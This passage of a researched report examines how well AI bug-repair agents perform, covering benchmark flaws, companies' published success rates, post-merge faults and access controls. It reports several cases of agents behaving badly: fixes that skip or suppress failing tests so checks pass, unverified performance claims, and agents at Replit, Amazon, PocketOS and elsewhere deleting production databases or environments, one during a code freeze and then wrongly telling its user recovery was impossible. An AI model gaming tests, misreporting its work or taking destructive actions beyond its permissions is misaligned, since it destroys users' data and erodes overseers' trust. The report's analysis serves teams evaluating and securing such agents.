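OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and come from past feature changes, so it is a less specific test of bug repair. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

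The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro judged 34.1 percent of its tasks broken. The main fault was lenient tests in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions in about another quarter. If agents could never pass the tasks in that quarter, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent. Models reached 80.3 percent, so they must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering the original code.

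### METR's study of maintainers

Even a fair test suite cannot show that a project would accept a patch. In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified results with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

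The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

The study's main result is that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that pass the tests, and this figure already includes this adjustment. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

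The baseline is imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 54 to 80 percent, so the adjusted score of 50 percent in the example could be anywhere from 43 to 63 percent. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Faults in behaviour matter most to a team deciding whether to deploy patches unread, because users would run into them immediately. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

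METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The maintainers had no continuous integration results to consult, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may understate what current models can do.

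There was weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was widening. Acceptance improved by 9.6 points a year less than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is too uncertain to show a trend.

METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit may have reached a different result because it deliberately examined tasks that a capable model kept failing, where faulty tests were most likely. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true rate could also be as high as about 19 percent.

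### FrontierCode and the decision to merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria, called blockers, cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch, while others cover matters such as style and readability. Tests, automatic checks and a language model apply the criteria, so the maintainers do not review each agent's patch themselves.

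This design avoids some of the faults in SWE-bench. If a patch names a function differently from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to match, which would have helped with the pyreverse task. FrontierCode can also check that the agent's own tests fail on the original code and that the patch doesn't change unrelated files.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with tasks from more repositories and reference solutions that change 89 percent more lines on average. The table shows how six of the eight models in its comparison scored on both versions.

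| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on the new version, higher than every model in Cognition's comparison.

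SWE-2, Cognition's own model, dropped from third place to sixth among the eight. Cognition trained it from Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), and Kimi K3 lost about as many points. SWE-2 more likely dropped because both models struggle with larger changes and stricter criteria than because Cognition had tuned it to the old tasks.

A score of 49.1 percent is an average across patches, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Since no patch can score more than 100 percent, at least 49.1 percent of patches must have passed every blocker. If those patches met 90 percent of the criteria by weight on average, about 55 percent of all patches would have passed.

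Some blockers also concern a patch's design rather than its behaviour. In one task from the original version, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest separately. The patch failed, although users would have seen the same text. The maintainer had a good reason to object, since a later change to the function could split the message, but this flaw is very different from an unfixed bug.

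The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug reported in one part of the code exists in a similar part too. This is directly relevant to production repair. Sentry's February outage came from an omission of this kind in its European code.

The choice of tasks also has a large effect on scores. On the original FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, but 89.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 74.1 percent on DeepSWE 1.1, two other tests of coding agents.

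Cognition plans to keep the original FrontierCode tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. This also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults like those in SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

### What benchmarks leave out

If someone turned Sentry's CHECKOUT-P1 example into a SWE-bench task, the agent would receive the inventory service's repository and an issue reporting that stock checks had become slow. It would still have to find the missing index, but it would not have to read traces, confirm that the bug was real, or work out which service contained it. Nobody would deploy the patch to see whether customers could pay again.

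SWE-bench also gives an agent no reason to decline a task, because every issue in it led to a code change and a wrong patch scores the same as no patch. An agent that submits patches for all 100 issues in a set, 40 of them wrong, scores 60 percent. So does an agent that submits 65 patches, five of them wrong, and abstains from the rest. But about 92 percent of the second agent's patches are right, which makes it a far better candidate for deployment without review. *RigorBench* (2026) surveyed nine major coding benchmarks and found that none measured whether agents abstain when they should.

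Scores on public projects probably overstate how well models would repair a company's private code. OpenAI's audit found models recalling fixes and release notes from well-known open-source projects, but models are unlikely to have seen the code for a company's internal payment service.

In production, agents may also have advantages that they lack on benchmarks, such as a stack trace from the failure, a chance to revise the patch after a reviewer comments, and a team that assigns them only suitable bugs. A benchmark score could therefore underestimate an agent's success rate on a carefully chosen set of routine errors, even if it overestimates the rate on production bugs in general.

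A few benchmarks come closer to production work. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, draws tasks from newly reported crashes in the kernel, the core of an operating system. According to DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* page, the agent has to reproduce each crash, find its cause and write a patch. The crashes are more recent than the models' training data, so the models are less likely to have memorised a fix. Fu and colleagues inject faults into running applications under a steady load of requests, but their benchmark has only 20 tasks across three applications. Clark and colleagues point out that earlier incident benchmarks mostly add one fault to an otherwise clean system, without the unrelated errors and events that surround a real failure.

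In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) combined several repair techniques and outperformed other methods on standard benchmarks, but found that none of the techniques worked on the realistic defects they saw in industry. Adding formal specifications helped language models write better tests for errors in logic and text handling but made little difference for familiar errors such as null pointers.

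Early attempts to repair industrial bugs predate current models, and later agents have done better. Google's agent found plausible patches for about a quarter of the bugs employees had reported, with up to 20 attempts at each.

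## Success rates in real use

The success rate a company reports for its repair agent depends on what the company counts as a success and what it divides by. A success can be a patch that passes its tests, a patch that somebody accepts, or a bug that stays fixed. The denominator might be every error that occurred, the errors the agent attempted, the patches it produced, the patches it showed to an engineer, or the patches the engineer merged. Few companies publish enough numbers for an outsider to convert one rate into another.

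### Google's FlowAgent

Google has published unusually complete counts for FlowAgent, an agent that repairs test failures. It works on changes that programmers have written but not yet submitted to the main code (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026, *Catching Developers in the Flow*). The failures are not production bugs, since no user has run the code, and the programmer who caused the failure is usually still working on the code.

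FlowAgent starts automatically when the tests fail. It reads the test logs and the change, then edits and tests the code for up to 30 minutes. If the tests pass, it posts the fix with a short explanation, and the programmer can preview and apply it. Google turned the agent on across the company in October 2025. The table gives the counts since then.

| Stage | Changes | Share of previous stage | Share of all |
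|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | | 100% |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| It obtained a fix | 421,818 | 53.9% | 16.4% |
| It posted the fix | 295,508 | 70.1% | 11.5% |
| The programmer previewed it | 65,069 | 22.0% | 2.5% |
| The programmer applied it | 28,554 | 43.9% | 1.1% |

The same system therefore has at least four success rates:

- 67 percent of its suggested fixes were correct, according to three experienced developers who judged 195 randomly selected cases.
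- Programmers applied 44 percent of the fixes they previewed.
- They applied a fix to 3.7 percent of the changes that FlowAgent attempted.
- They applied a fix to 1.1 percent of all the changes with failing tests.

The lowest rate mostly reflects which changes FlowAgent attempts and whether programmers open its suggestions. It skips a change if, for example, the test was already failing, an automated tool wrote the change, or the change is longer than 1,000 lines. It also discarded fixes for 126,310 changes because the programmer had already edited or submitted the code. FlowAgent takes a median of about 10 minutes to produce a fix, but a quarter of programmers are editing again within 7 minutes of the failure. Programmers never opened 78 percent of the fixes it posted.

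Programmers sometimes don't apply a fix even when it is correct. One programmer confirmed that FlowAgent's suggestion was right, but had seen it only after finding the cause by hand. Others read the fix and typed it in themselves. Programmers applied 60 percent of the fixes they previewed in Google's code editor, compared with 38 percent in its code-review tool. The same agent wrote the fixes in both, so convenience and habit probably explain much of the difference.

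Some of the unused fixes were wrong even though the tests passed. One marked the failing test to be skipped, and another caught the error from the failed check so that the test would pass. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to reject fixes that remove tests or undo the programmer's change.

The 67 percent comes from 195 cases that all had a fix to review, but in production FlowAgent finds a fix in only 54 percent of its attempts. If two thirds of those fixes are correct, about 36 percent of attempts produce a correct fix, roughly ten times the share that programmers apply. This estimate is rough, partly because the reviewers did not own the code they were judging.

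### Meta's Engineering Agent

Meta's Engineering Agent also starts from failing tests, but in code already merged into the main codebase. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent published 1,589 patches between February and April 2025. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 31.5 percent of the reviewed patches and 25.5 percent of all published ones.

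The agent published a patch only if the broken test passed, a language model approved the patch, and continuous integration found no problems. A success rate based on published patches therefore excludes every failure for which the agent produced no patch that met these conditions. In Meta's benchmark of 123 past failures, the agent solved 42.3 percent at the first attempt. If it did equally well in production, at most about 11 percent of its attempts would have led to a merged patch.

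The researchers also sorted 100 comments from engineers by theme. In 47, engineers mainly complained that somebody had already fixed the test or that the test failed intermittently. These patches may have been harmless or even correct, but nobody needed them. Another 19 described partly correct patches that engineers found useful as a starting point. Engineers sometimes merged an imperfect patch because it was better than the existing code, so a merged patch was not always a complete fix.

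Eleven comments were about patches that made sense in the code but not in production. One patch would have removed a setting that a live program was using. The comments came from a feedback group open to any employee, so they are a poor guide to how common each problem was. But this kind of mistake is particularly worrying when nobody reviews the patches, because the agent's tests had passed and the engineer who caught it had information about the live system that the agent lacked.

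### Passerine and correct patches

An engineer's decision to merge a patch is only indirect evidence that the patch is correct. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked by hand whether patches from Google's repair agent, Passerine, were correct. They gave the agent 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs that Google had already fixed, and counted a patch as correct if it did the same thing as the developers' own fix.

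| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | At least one plausible patch | At least one correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order checker | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| All machine reports | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The test-order checker finds tests that fail when they run in a particular order. Passerine's success rate on these bugs was much lower once the researchers read its patches, because the automatic check tried only one failing order, and a patch could fix that order but leave others broken. For the bugs that people had reported, a hidden test from the developers' fix was a stricter check, and 14 of the 20 bugs with a plausible patch also had a correct one.

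These rates come from replaying old bugs, so they are closer to benchmark scores than to deployment results. Rondon and colleagues also left out bugs that needed screenshots, fixes of 150 lines or more, and bugs without a reliable test, so the rates for all Google bugs would probably have been lower. But the agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

Allowing 20 attempts also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. In the table, a bug counts as fixed if any one of Passerine's patches was correct, but a team with 20 patches would still have to find the right one. Google's later filters address this problem.

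### Production errors

Figures for errors from live systems are much scarcer. Sentry reported in July 2026 that the merge rate for pull requests from Seer's Autofix feature had risen from 41 to 46 percent in six months. This rate covers only the pull requests that Seer opened, so it excludes errors that Seer never attempted and investigations that ended without a patch.

Sentry does not give the number of pull requests, but it probably has far more than the 750 or so per period needed to tell a rise from 41 to 46 percent apart from chance. The cause of the rise is unclear without separate rates for each type of bug. Sentry says that six months earlier Autofix was mostly adding checks for missing values, and that it can now trace a problem to a dropped index in another service. If the typical bug became harder, the agent improved by more than five points. But customers may also have become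 more willing to merge its patches.

*How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count* (Phillips) describes how Cloudflare's agents handle users' bug reports for Astro, an open-source framework for building websites. Separate agents reproduce the bug, find its cause, check whether the behaviour is intentional, and write a fix. The system then builds a preview release with the fix, which the user who reported the bug can try in their own project. A pull request opens only if that user confirms that the fix works.

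Having the reporter test the fix is a better check than most agents get, because the reporter has the exact setup in which the bug appeared, but it will not catch everything. The agents repeatedly tried to fix a group of related bugs by changing one condition in the code. The change fixed each reported bug but broke something else, and no test covered that condition. The agents stopped making the change after the maintainers added a comment explaining what the condition was for.

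Since Cloudflare began using the agents, the number of open issues has fallen from more than 200 to about 30. Phillips says that the team did not reduce the number by closing old reports unread. But issues also close when the agents find that the behaviour was intentional, and Phillips does not say how many fixes the project merged. The drop, like Block's count of verified fixes, is evidence of useful work but not a success rate.

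Datadog, a Sentry competitor, announced a similar agent called Bits Code in June 2026. In TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026), the analyst Torsten Volk wrote that nobody outside Datadog yet had data on the quality of the agent's fixes or on how often the process finished without human help.

### Microsoft and open-source projects

Microsoft has published results for GitHub's Copilot coding agent in the repository for the .NET runtime, which runs programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the agent opened 878 pull requests. Maintainers merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, and 90 were still open. Microsoft reports a success rate of 67.9 percent, which excludes the open pull requests. Counting them as unmerged would lower the rate to 60.9 percent.

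For bug fixes alone, the rate was 69.4 percent. The conditions were easier than in METR's study, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass a benchmark's tests. A maintainer chose every task, often because the problem was clear and the agent seemed able to fix it, and the agent could revise its patch after a review.

The agent's access to tools also seems to have mattered a lot. At first, a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed to build the code, so it proposed fixes it could not compile or test. Maintainers merged 38.1 percent of the pull requests from this period and 69 percent of later ones. Microsoft attributes the increase to better preparation, although the models and the choice of tasks probably improved over the same months.

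Some of the closed pull requests were useful. One maintainer asked the agent to make .NET reject an odd form of search pattern, and the agent had to alter several existing tests to do so. The maintainer saw from those tests that .NET accepted the pattern on purpose, and therefore closed both the pull request and the original issue.

Across open-source projects more generally, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) gives a merge rate of 65.0 percent for agents' fixes, a little below the 71.5 percent for agents' pull requests of all kinds in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). The rate for fixes varied widely by agent: 81.6 percent for OpenAI's Codex, 42.9 percent for Cognition's Devin and 42.4 percent for Copilot. Claude Code's rate was 57.4 percent, or 72.5 percent excluding the 24 of its 115 pull requests that were still open.

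These figures are a poor basis for ranking the agents. Codex opens pull requests from its user's account, and the user can often merge them without anyone else's approval. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so someone else has to accept their work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 717 agent pull requests, also warns that merge rates reflect both an agent's ability and how a project works. Only 35.7 percent of the rejections in the study reflected a clear failure by the agent.

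### Claimed speed-ups that did not hold

Merge rates can also make agents look better than they are. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems, such as slow code or excessive memory use, in open-source projects. Maintainers had merged 57 percent of the 1,105 fixes that were no longer open.

Acceptance was lower in popular repositories, falling from 64 percent in the third with the fewest GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) to 61 percent in the middle third and 44 percent in the top third. Large projects may be stricter, but the pattern varied by agent. Copilot's rate fell from 61 to 42 percent between the smallest and largest repositories, while Codex's barely changed and Devin's rose. A project's history with agents predicted acceptance better. Projects that had merged none of an agent's earlier work accepted about a third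 or slightly more of its performance fixes, while those with a long record of merging its work accepted 70 percent.

To find out whether rejected fixes worked, Qi and colleagues selected 30 whose descriptions included a measurement, and managed to run 23. They counted a claim as reproduced if the program gained at least half of the claimed improvement or, when the claim gave no number, ran at least 1.2 times as fast. They reproduced six of the 23 claims, reproduced four in part, and could not reproduce the other 13. Six of those 13 fixes made the program slower. One was meant to let a database engine stop early when a user asked for only a few rows, but it made a query on a 1,000-row table 80 times slower.

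The researchers separately tested 30 merged fixes, with more careful measurements. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests did not cover.

The merged fixes did better, but this is weak evidence that maintainers can recognise good fixes, because Qi and colleagues chose and measured the two groups differently and both samples are small. In many cases nobody seems to have checked the fix before merging it. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a Codex fix four minutes after it appeared. The fix was supposed to save calculated frequencies for reuse, but the code never recorded which audio they belonged to, so the program kept recalculating them.

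### The rates side by side

The table sets out the main figures with their denominators.

| System | Type of bug | What the rate counts | Rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowAgent | Test failures before submission | Correct fixes, out of 195 judged | 67% | Ziftci and colleagues, Google |
| FlowAgent | Same | Applied, out of 65,069 previewed | 44% | Same |
| FlowAgent | Same | Applied, out of 781,874 attempted | 3.7% | Same |
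| FlowAgent | Same | Applied, out of all 2,567,829 | 1.1% | Same |
| Engineering Agent | Test failures in merged code | Merged, out of 1,589 published patches | 25.5% | Maddila and colleagues, Meta |
| Passerine | Machine-reported bugs | A correct patch in 20 attempts, out of 100 selected bugs | 43% | Rondon and colleagues, Google |
| Passerine | Human-reported bugs | A correct patch in 20 attempts, out of 78 selected bugs | 17.9% | Same |
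| Seer Autofix | Production errors | Merged, out of pull requests opened (number not given) | 46% | Sentry |
| Copilot in .NET | Bugs that maintainers assigned | Merged, out of pull requests merged or closed | 69.4% | Microsoft |
| Six agents in open source | Performance problems | Merged, out of 1,105 merged or closed | 57% | Qi and colleagues, independent researchers |

Only the last row comes from researchers with no stake in the agents. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, and the other companies measured systems they had built. Sentry's row is the only one that covers errors from live systems and the only one without a sample size.

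A team estimating what share of its production errors an agent would fix has to multiply several rates, most of which nobody has published. Suppose an agent attempts 30 percent of a company's errors, produces a patch for half of those, and the team merges 46 percent of the patches. The agent would fix at most about 7 percent of all the errors, since some merged patches may be incorrect. The first two rates are invented but close to FlowAgent's.

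### Which bugs agents fix most often

Agents do best when the report includes a way to reproduce the bug. Sanitizers and Google's test-order checker include this automatically, but people often leave it out. When Passerine failed to fix a machine-reported bug, it still edited the right file 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for human-reported bugs, where it usually failed before finding the place to make a change.

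A narrow, well-defined task also helps. In the .NET repository, maintainers merged 80 percent of the agent's changes of up to ten lines and 64 percent of those between 101 and 500 lines. But the rate rose again to about 72 percent for changes of more than 1,000 lines, many of which Microsoft thinks were mechanical. Removing obsolete code had the highest success rate of any category, at 84.7 percent.

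The third advantage is having an easy and reliable way to check the fix. A null-pointer crash either happens or does not, and engineers accepted most of the patches for these crashes that passed Google's strictest filter. Performance problems are harder to check because timings vary between runs, and a test that checks only the program's output will pass whether or not the program is faster. Performance problems had one of the lowest success rates in the .NET repository, at 54.5 percent.

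Sentry's list of bugs that still need a person is consistent with this. It includes bugs that require a judgement about the product, bugs in code the agent cannot access, and bugs with too little telemetry to trace the cause. People also tend to give agents the tasks that seem easiest, so success rates would probably drop if agents had to take every incoming bug.

### What happens after the merge

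A merge rate does not measure how patches perform after they are merged. A merged patch may break something else, fix only part of the problem, or stop working when the surrounding code changes. For production errors, the most useful figure would be the share of merged fixes that the team later reverts or whose error comes back. Neither Sentry nor Cloudflare reports this figure, and the closest substitutes come from open-source projects.

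In the .NET repository, maintainers had reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests by March 2026, or 0.6 percent, compared with 0.8 percent of other merged pull requests. With only three cases, the agent's true rate could be from about 0.1 to 1.6 percent. Microsoft counted reverts by searching the titles of later pull requests for the word "revert", so it may have missed some. Maintainers of a project where mistakes affect millions of people had also reviewed and approved these patches, so the figure is little help in predicting how unreviewed patches would fare.

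Developers often fix a bad change with another patch instead of reverting it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took 4,505 merged agent pull requests from popular open-source projects and searched for later fixes to the same files within 30 days. They found at least one for 22.9 percent of the pull requests, but many of these fixes were unrelated to the agent's change. After people and a language model checked each match, the share with a genuine follow-up fix fell to 4.5 percent. Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

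The researchers compared agents with people only over the dates for which they had data on both. In that period, 3.68 percent of agents' merged pull requests needed a follow-up fix, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, which could account for some of the gap.

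The 4.5 percent figure covers new features, documentation and other changes as well as bug fixes. It also excludes any fault that nobody noticed or repaired within a month, so the real share of faulty changes is probably higher. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, so today's agents may do better.

Another approach is to measure how long agents' code lasts before somebody changes it, but this can easily mislead. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways, 22 of which compared Devin's code with human code across repositories. When the analysis treated every line as independent, developers appeared to change Devin's code sooner in 15 of these 22 comparisons. But one commit often changes many lines at once, and when the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference,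 no more than they would expect by chance. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

Revert rates may also differ between agents. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a 90-day study by Kraishan in which developers reverted Devin's pull requests more often, although no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code. Neither measure is specific to bugs, since developers also change correct code when they add features.

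Even a correct fix may be incomplete. In the .NET repository, Copilot fixed a bug in Base64 decoding (converting text back into data) that appeared when the input contained spaces and there was little room for the output. After maintainers merged the fix, the developer who had reported the bug found other variations of it, reopened the issue and wrote a second patch. The agent's code stayed in place unchanged, so the fix would count as a complete success if success were measured by reverts.

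Sentry could measure how often Autofix patches work in production, because it already detects when a resolved error returns. It could follow every merged Autofix patch for 90 days and publish the share whose error came back, alongside the same figure for human-written patches. To catch patches that only hide an error, Sentry would also need to check that users could do what the bug had prevented, such as completing a payment.

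## Access limits, untrusted error data and past incidents

A repair agent has to read a company's telemetry, change its code and run its tests. The access it gets for this work determines how much harm a mistake or an attack can do.

### What each stage needs

Agents access other systems with credentials, usually tokens, which are strings that identify a program to a service. The service checks which actions a token allows and refuses the rest, so a token's permissions restrict an agent more reliably than instructions do. An agent may misunderstand or ignore an instruction not to change the production database, but if its token only permits reading, it can't delete a table.

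| Stage | Access the agent needs | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Reading telemetry, source code and deployment history | Any right to change them |
| Writing the patch | Writing to its own branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and opening a pull request | Merging, and editing the rules that decide what may merge |
| Testing | Running commands in a sandbox, with invented data and approved software packages | Production credentials and the open internet |
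| Deployment | Asking a separate service to release a merged change | The credential which that service uses |

If agents have separate credentials, the one that reads errors cannot change production directly. In Sentry's CHECKOUT-P1 example, one agent could find the missing index with a read-only token. It would pass its diagnosis to a second agent, which could write the migration on a branch but could not reach the live database. After the checks, a deployment service would run the migration with its own credential. If an attacker misled the first agent, the database would still reject any command that agent sent to change data.

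The attacker might still influence the second agent through the diagnosis. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes agents that defend computer systems against intruders, adds fixed checks between the diagnosis and the action. The model only investigates and writes a report. Ordinary code then checks the report against a list of what that agent may propose, and confirms that every target in the report appeared in that session's telemetry. A separate component with limited rights carries out the action. These checks stop a model from inventing a target, but they rely on the telemetry source being trustworthy, so a false log entry could still pass them.

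If a pipeline merges and deploys automatically, an agent that can write to a branch can in effect change production, with only the automatic checks to stop it. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit those checks. The machine that tests the branch shouldn't hold production credentials either, because it runs whatever code the agent writes.

Access limits can also be too tight, as with the firewall that kept Copilot from building its code in the .NET repository. A list of approved package sources would have let it build and test without full internet access.

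*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that combines most of these measures. It gives agents an identity, limits their actions by policy and isolates their work. In tests, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. A logged failure is a good outcome for a repair agent, since a person can then take over the bug.

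### Patches and direct commands

A patch affects users only after the pipeline releases it. Tests can reject it and a reviewer can read it before then, and the team can usually return to the old version afterwards. A direct command, such as one that deletes a server or database, takes effect as soon as the service accepts it, without a test suite running first, and there may be no earlier version to return to.

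Some direct commands are fairly safe because they are easy to undo. For example, a team could remove an index like the one that Factory's agent created. Deleting a database is riskier because the data may exist nowhere else.

Database migrations pass through the pipeline like any other code, but they act on live data when they run. If a migration deletes a column of phone numbers, reverting the code will bring back an empty column. Tests on invented data may not reveal the loss. A team could let an agent add an index through the normal pipeline but require a person's approval, and a recent backup, for any migration that deletes data.

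Teams can also send infrastructure changes through the pipeline by describing their servers and permissions in files. The agent then edits a file, and others can inspect the change before a separate service applies it. This is slower than giving the agent an administrator's token, which is probably why people still do that during an outage.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's Kiro agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small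 but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. It then made peer review mandatory for production access.

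The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is at least partly about which business was affected.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's rebuttal did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. If that is right, the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but the decision to do so was still the agent's. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same, but an engineer might well have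 hesitated before deleting a live environment to solve a problem inside it.

Kiro lacked a narrow role and an approval step that its operator's permissions could not bypass. It is unclear whether Kiro was repairing a bug. The senior employee spoke of resolving issues, but neither side identified a defect in the code.

Amazon also disputed reports about its retail site. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal meeting about recent outages (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

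Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, so the missing control was a limit on how many users and systems one bad change can harm (its "blast radius"). Restricting an agent's permissions would not have helped, because a person made the change. But a repair agent that reads internal documents can pick up the same outdated advice, and it may have no colleague to ask.

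### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using it to build a web app. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a press account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

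Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. These controls had been missing during the incident, when the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had a working connection to the live data. The agent was building an app at the time, not repairing a production bug.

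In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and the backups stored with it, and was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had been doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production data.

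The agent was therefore fixing a fault, but the fault was in a test copy and affected no customers. It found the token it used for the deletion in a file unrelated to its task, according to a summary on bubbles.town, a link-sharing site. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete production volumes. The hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. A token limited to its purpose, a sandbox without that file, a confirmation step, or backups stored elsewhere would have prevented or reduced the loss.

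PocketOS eventually recovered its data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution about the details, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's explanation of what it did. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence, but the facts about the token's permissions and the location of the backups do not depend on that account.

In a similar case in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, according to the Russian trade-press report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, without separate credentials for testing and production. The report is labelled "migration", which suggests that the agent was changing a database's structure,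 not repairing a bug.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, so it may have an interest in emphasizing these risks. The count also can't be turned into an accident rate without knowing how many times agents did similar work safely.

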